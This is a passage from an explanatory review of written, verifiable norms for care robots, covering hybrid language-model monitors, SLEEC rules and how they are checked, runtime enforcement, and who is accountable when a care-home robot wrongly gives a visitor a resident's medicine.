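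| Refusal | A model rewords the reason and adds that the resident is asleep | The visitor could not, but someone could compare the robot's words with the stored reason |
| Record | The log lists the visitor as a nurse | Only someone who compared it with other evidence, such as the staff rota |

When the robot is too strict, the error is usually found quickly because somebody wants the inhaler and complains. Errors that make it too lenient can go unnoticed for months, since a visitor who receives the pills has no reason to report a fault and the log records no broken rule. The home would therefore have to test for these errors, for example by sending a staff member in ordinary clothes to ask for medicines.

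The home could partly remedy the error at the checking step by forbidding any state in which a visitor has a medicine because of something the robot did, instead of forbidding the robot to hand one over. DIARC's early list of impermissible states served this purpose. But under such a rule, the robot would have to predict that a visitor will pick up a bottle left beside her, which is much harder than recognising a forbidden action.

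Better logic would not stop the robot from mistaking the visitor in the blue tunic for staff. Staff badges that the robot could scan would probably prevent more mistaken hand-overs than a more rigorous proof about the norm.

### What happens to the four objections

The hybrid deals with much of the argument from stability. Once the robot has established that the object is a medicine and the person is not a nurse, the monitor gives the same verdict every time, and a new version of the model cannot change the norm. But a model still translates the visitor's words into symbols. If it maps "Mum's tablets" to a medicine but "the little white bottle" to an unclassified object, the verdict will change with the wording. In the Tufts experiment, correct variable binding fell moderately when requests were indirect, as polite requests often are. Testers can check for this fault directly by wording one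 request in many ways and comparing the resulting symbols.

The home can inspect and correct the list of norms, but it still can't follow how the model arrived at a proposed norm or interpreted a request. This matters more for interpreting requests than for proposing norms, because the nurse can judge a draft norm without knowing where it came from, while nobody reviews each request before the robot acts on it.

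This approach answers the argument from justification more completely than the other arguments. When the monitor blocks an action, the norm that the robot cites is the one that stopped it, provided that the program builds the reason itself or a model rewords it without changing the content. If a model decides a case that the stored norms don't cover, the original objection still applies to the model's stated reason.

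The hybrid supports accountability by providing a norm that someone can correct and a record of how the robot used it. Whether anyone has to answer for that norm depends on how the home and its suppliers divide responsibility.

Missing norms remain the hardest problem, and the designer has to decide what the robot does when no stored norm applies. The monitor built by Yang and colleagues allows anything that no formula forbids, so a missing norm causes no visible fault. A robot that refused everything not on its list would be of little use, and one that always asked a nurse would soon frustrate the staff. Savarimuthu and colleagues would have the robot ask a language model, which makes the model the source of norms again in the cases that nobody has reviewed.

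A designer could limit this risk by letting the model stop an action and call a nurse, but not lift a stored ban. The model might then call a nurse needlessly over a cup of tea, but if it missed a real danger, the resident would still have whatever protection the stored norms provide.

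## 2022–2026: What written norms add to accountability, and what they leave out

If the care-home robot gives a stranger a resident's pills, the family will want to know what happened, who was at fault and what the home will do about it. The critics argue that written norms make these questions easier to answer, because people can trace the mistake to something a person set and can correct. Whether that is true depends on what accountability involves, and researchers use the word in very different ways. Cranefield and Oren's *Designing for Accountable Agents* cites a review of 217 articles on non-governmental organisations that found 113 conceptions of accountability.

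On most accounts, accountability is a relation between someone who must explain their conduct and someone entitled to demand the explanation. The first explains what they did, the two debate it, and the second then reaches a judgment. A remedy may follow even if nobody was to blame. It can correct the error, compensate the victim, punish someone or prevent a repetition.

Cranefield and Oren illustrate this with an imaginary earthquake. A robot carrying supplies gives way to a rescue robot, takes a longer route and meets an obstacle missing from its map. The supplies arrive hours late, and injured people get worse. The operator asks the robot why it did not request a new aerial survey. The robot cites a norm that allows such requests only if the mission's priority is above 5 and the latest map is at least a day old. Its mission had a high enough priority, but its map was two hours old. The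 operator lowers the minimum map age to one hour for earthquakes and sends a drone with the urgent supplies.

The operator also tells the mapping drones to postpone maintenance so they can fly more often, and a few days later several stop working. The operator's supervisor discovers that the operator never consulted a technician, and introduces a norm that requires consulting one in future. So a correction can cause new harm, and some important norms are instructions to people.

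### What a stored norm supplies at each stage

The care home could go through the same stages after the mistake with the pills:

| Stage | With a stored norm | With only a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Account | The norm that allowed the hand-over, its version and the facts the robot used | The prompt, the model's version and the reason it generated |
| Debate | A repeat of the same check with different facts | A new answer to a changed prompt |
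| Judgment | The person who wrote or approved the norm | The people who chose the model and wrote the prompt |
| Remedy | A change to one norm, which stays until someone changes it again | A new prompt or more training, with less certain effects on other requests |

Writing a norm in logic does not automatically give it an author or a version number, so the home has to record who approved each version and when. If the manager approved a stricter medicines norm on Monday but the robot was still using the old one on Tuesday, only a record of versions would show that the fault was in updating the robot.

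A developer can keep similar records for a language model, and a norm in a prompt can also have a named author. The advantage of stored norms is therefore smaller than critics sometimes suggest. It is mainly that people can trace an action to the stored norm behind it, while a language model's stated reason may not show what led to its action, and that a corrected norm still applies when the next visitor words the request differently.

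The robot must also keep enough information to give an account. Cranefield and Oren propose that the robot record the state of the world when it made a decision, the options it considered, its reasons and the results. They leave open how much detail is enough. Such records can raise privacy problems, since a care home's log would contain residents' medical details. Few managers could read a complete log, so the robot would have to select what to report and answer further questions.

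Cranefield and Oren suggest using language models at this point as advisers on debates, judgments and remedies, because these tasks can require creativity and the models' training text contains many examples of people holding one another to account. A model might suggest questions for the manager to ask, or point out that a proposed remedy would overburden the nurses. They want tests of how well models do this and how often the models make things up. Bad advice would do limited harm as long as the manager could check it against the original log.

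Good records are not enough, however. *Designing for Accountable Agents* cites Jonathan Fox's conclusion, from research on human institutions, that transparency does not necessarily produce accountability. Someone must also be able to demand answers and, for full accountability, to impose sanctions or require compensation. A family gains little from the robot's written norms if it cannot see the log or cannot make the home act on it.

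### Turning a principle into a rule

The most developed current practice for writing a robot's norms uses SLEEC rules, named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural concerns they cover. Calinescu and colleagues describe one example, a home-care robot. Their process runs in stages, from listing the robot's abilities to verifying the finished system, and a team that cannot complete a stage stops the project. The researchers count this as a good outcome because it keeps a robot that could violate norms out of people's homes.

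To elicit the rules, a group that includes ethicists, lawyers, developers, regulators and users starts with a principle such as respect for autonomy. It then looks for something concrete that can stand in for the principle, such as whether the person assents, and for a way the robot can detect it, such as speech recognition. Finally, the group writes a rule. One of the rules for the home-care robot is:

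> when MealTime then InformUser within 10 minutes
> unless userOccupied then RemindLater

A timer triggers the rule at the scheduled mealtime, and the robot has ten minutes to tell the user. If the user is busy with something personal, the exception requires the robot to remind them later instead. Each name in the rule stands for something the robot must be able to detect or do, so engineers can also see from the rule which abilities the robot needs. A carer who reads the rule can ask how much later the reminder will come, which matters for someone with memory problems.

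Exceptions are harder to write than they look. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that helps people dress and might expose them to passers-by. Its rule is "when DressingRequest then DressingStarted within 10 minutes unless curtainsOpen". In this notation, an exception with no alternative action only cancels the duty. When the curtains are open, the robot no longer has to start dressing the patient within ten minutes, but the rule still allows it to. Protecting the patient's privacy requires a separate rule that forbids dressing while the curtains are open.

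A rule can also have several exceptions. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) includes nine rules for a robot that supports patients with diabetes at a rehabilitation centre. Under one rule, when a patient is not exercising, the robot should wait a minute and show the next exercise. If the patient has done too few repetitions, it should offer encouragement instead. If it has already offered encouragement, it should ask on its screen what the patient wants. If the exercises have caused physical problems, it should suspend the session and alert a nurse.

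De Sanctis and colleagues explain that the robot checks for physical problems only after encouraging the patient, to avoid needless interruptions. A patient who stopped because of pain might therefore first hear that they should keep going. The researchers acknowledge that the robot's main program, not this rule, should deal with severe problems. A physiotherapist who read the rule might still object to the order, and could do so before any patient got hurt. The rule also has an identifier, and the researchers list the ethical principles behind each part of it, so a critic can dispute the reasoning as well as the wording.

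### Checking the rules and the robot

*LEGOS-SLEEC*, the checking program whose trial with eight specialists produced 233 rules, looks for five kinds of problem. A rule can conflict with the others whenever it applies, or only in particular situations. It can also be redundant because the other rules already imply it. A set of rules can be too weak to prevent a known harm, or so strict that the robot cannot do its job.

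Redundancy is the least serious of these problems, but *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) notes that it makes rules harder to manage as they change. Suppose the care home has one rule that only nursing staff may receive medicines and another that visitors may not. The second rule is redundant as long as no visitor is on the nursing staff. If the manager later changes only the first rule to let a resident's daughter collect his pills, the change will have no effect because the second rule will still block her.

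Some conflicts appear only when three or more rules are checked together. To take an invented example, one rule requires the robot to leave by the front or back door when an alarm sounds, a second bars it from the front door during visiting hours, and a third bars it from the back door during deliveries. If the alarm sounds during a delivery in visiting hours, the robot can obey any two of these rules but not all three. Calinescu and colleagues therefore use one method to compare rules in pairs and another to examine the whole set.

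Feng and colleagues report 62 problems in 233 rules, about one for every four rules. The later paper on LEGOS-SLEEC reports 40 in what appear to be the same rules, perhaps because it counts problems differently.

Even when a set of rules is sound, the robot may not follow it. To check, engineers describe the robot's behaviour in a diagram with a precise mathematical meaning, and a program searches for a sequence of events that would break a rule. In the example from Calinescu and colleagues, the engineers had mistakenly let the robot finish its current task before responding to an emergency. The program found a case in which the user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients, and the robot calls for help after five minutes, although the rule allows only four. The program gives the engineers the exact order of events, so they can change the design before building the robot.

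De Sanctis and colleagues instead enforce their rules while the robot is working, using a separate program that monitors its behaviour and steps in when a rule applies. In their tests, in simulation and on a real robot, this added a negligible delay. People can add or remove a rule without rewriting the rest of the robot's software. A home could therefore make a correction quickly after an incident, though it would still need to check the new rule against the old ones.

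### What SLEEC has not solved

Calinescu and colleagues describe several open challenges besides deciding when a set of rules is complete enough. One is that international principles are too general for a developer to work out from them what a dressing robot should do. The researchers suggest more guidance for particular sectors and shared collections of rules for similar robots.

People may also agree on a principle but not on what it requires, and principles can conflict, as when safety limits a resident's autonomy. The researchers call for ways to negotiate such disagreements and decide when the discussion should end. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) proposes expressing SLEEC rules in fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. This could help a robot handle dilemmas in which several concerns apply to different degrees, but people would still have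 to decide how much each concern matters.

Engineers also face the difficulty of connecting the words in a rule to what the robot senses and does. Scheutz and Little admit that explicit systems have this problem even with an instruction as plain as "do not steal". Timing adds to the problem because a resident's consent may last for days, while the robot updates its picture of the world several times a second. Someone must therefore decide how often the robot should ask again. Recognising small differences between situations can also take more computing power than a robot has.

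A robot may have to adapt to a resident's culture or preferences after the team has verified its rules, and nobody yet has a good general way to do this while preserving the guarantees from verification. The people involved also need training, because specialists in law or ethics sometimes ask for rules that no robot could follow, and engineers can miss what a rule is meant to protect.

### Norms that lie partly outside the robot

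One of the most serious objections to relying on stored norms comes from the Tufts laboratory itself. Arnold and Scheutz (2022) argue in *Extended Norms* that neither learned preferences nor explicit norms may be enough for robots that work with people. In real situations, automated processes and people who improvise may each have part of the information and do part of the reasoning, and they have to coordinate as events unfold. The robot and the people around it may even have to negotiate what kind of situation they are in.

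They draw on the philosophical idea of the extended mind, which holds that a notebook someone relies on can be part of that person's memory. Similarly, a norm may depend on things outside the robot. The care home's medicines norm works only with staff badges, a locked cupboard and an up-to-date rota. It may also depend on a nurse deciding in the corridor that a temporary worker counts as staff.

This makes mistakes harder to trace. Suppose the rota still lists a nurse who left last week, and the robot gives her a bottle of pills. The stored norm is correct, and the robot applied it properly to the information it had. The fault lies with whoever should have updated the rota, and an investigator who looked only at the norm would miss it. If a nurse had approved the hand-over with a nod, the robot's log might not record that decision.

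Arnold and Scheutz still see a use for explicit norms, but they want explicit guidance to cover the joint activity of people and machines, instead of existing only as separate statements inside the robot. For a care home, this would mean writing down who maintains the rota and who may approve an exception, and recording approvals where both staff and robot can find them. This would add paperwork, and Cranefield and Oren warn that organisations often respond to failures by adding procedures for everyone, including people who have done nothing wrong.

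### When the written norm is a bad one

Coggins and Steinert (2023) question whether a robot should follow the community's norms, which everything so far has assumed, and list seven problems with robots that do. A robot may favour one group's norms, impose norms on people for their own good, or let a majority overrule a minority. It may follow norms that most people privately dislike, reinforce habits that people want to break, or stick to outdated norms. Its presence may also change people's norms for the worse.

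Several of these problems come from how people choose the norms. In one of the researchers' examples, a western European company asks people who work in or study the service industry which norms a receptionist robot should follow. The resulting robot asks visitors to remove anything covering their faces. The people who chose the norms may consider this polite, but some Muslim women would find it disrespectful. Voting does not solve the problem, because if 51% of users want a norm and 49% object, almost half of them will think the robot behaves badly.

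Surveys can also mislead because people sometimes support a norm only because they believe everyone else does. Coggins and Steinert cite research on students who disliked heavy drinking but wrongly thought their friends approved of it. Malle and colleagues would build a robot's starting norms partly from community surveys, so this problem could affect their method. A robot that followed such a norm would make the problem worse, since its behaviour would look like further evidence that the norm was popular.

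The critics value explicit norms partly because corrections to them last, but an unjust or outdated written norm also lasts until someone removes it. Updating norms automatically has its own risks. When a few people start to ignore a norm, a robot cannot easily tell whether they are misbehaving or leading a change that others will soon accept. It can hold the change back by reacting too slowly or pick up bad manners by reacting too quickly.

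Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, likewise expect a community's norms to stop matching its members' values as people join, leave and change their minds. They propose detecting the mismatch and then refining the norms or influencing people's values. The worry about paternalism would be especially strong if a robot tried to change residents' values to fit its rules.

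Arnold and Scheutz replied briefly in 2023 and accepted that the criticism deserved a fuller answer. They point out that efforts to change society often rely on norms too, that any robot sharing a space with people will encounter norms whether or not it represents them, and that a robot without explicit norms is just as vulnerable to error, deception and bad intentions. They think it better to state norms and keep refining them, because people can then find and criticise the robot's judgments.

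This reply is convincing when written norms are compared with learned ones. Coggins and Steinert themselves warn that a robot could pick up unpopular norms by watching people, or outdated ones from old children's stories. A language model trained on decades of text could have the same faults, and nobody could read through its norms to find them. But a list helps only if the people it affects can see it and have some power to change it. The visitor offended by the receptionist robot has probably never seen the list. A company could partly address this by giving every norm a review date and asking people outside the original group to examine it. Coggins and Steinert also recommend involving marginalised groups in the design, and they do not want researchers to give up on robots that follow norms.

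### Who has to answer for the robot

A more basic objection is that the robot's norms have little to do with accountability, because a robot cannot be the one who answers. Kroll's account, which places the duty on those who create, operate and control a system, suggests an argument of this kind:

1. Accountability requires someone who can bear the consequences of a judgment, such as paying compensation or losing a licence.
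2. A robot has no money, licence or reputation of its own to lose.
3. Only people and organisations can therefore answer for what a robot does.
4. The format of the robot's norms matters only as evidence of what those people and organisations did.

Cranefield and Oren would question the first premise. They think accountability serves learning and improvement as well as control, and a robot can take part in the learning and improvement by giving an account and accepting a new norm. But they deliberately leave out how the organisations that build and use AI should answer for it, which a bereaved family will care about far more than the robot's part in the discussion.

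Researchers who build explicit norm systems can accept most of the argument. Arnold and Scheutz warn that people may deflect accountability from a robot's designers if they promote the robot as a genuine moral agent. On this view, written norms are useful because they help establish which people are responsible. After the mistake with the pills, the manufacturer might blame the home's prompt while the home blamed the manufacturer's model. A log of the norm, its version and the facts the robot relied on could show whether the manager had approved a bad norm, the camera had misidentified the visitor or somebody had neglected the rota.

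Other evidence may matter just as much. If the home tested the robot with 200 requests, saw it give pills to strangers twice and put it into service anyway, that would be a serious failing whatever format the norms were in. Records of tests, complaints and purchases can show what people knew without revealing how the robot works inside.

Written norms can also give an organisation a convenient defence. Arnold and Scheutz describe a delivery robot in Pittsburgh that stopped in a kerb ramp and blocked a person in a wheelchair from crossing the road. A robot could do this while obeying every rule about traffic lights and keeping its distance, and its owner could produce a log to prove it. The log would not show whether the owner should have had a rule about kerb ramps.

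People normally answer such questions by looking at accepted practice. Cranefield and Oren give the example of a city that builds its drains to handle a storm expected once in 20 years. If a once-in-a-century storm floods the streets, the city has a reasonable defence if other cities build to the same standard. Robot makers have no comparable standard for how many situations a set of norms must cover. After an accident in a situation that no rule covered, a court or regulator would have to decide for itself whether the gap was excusable.
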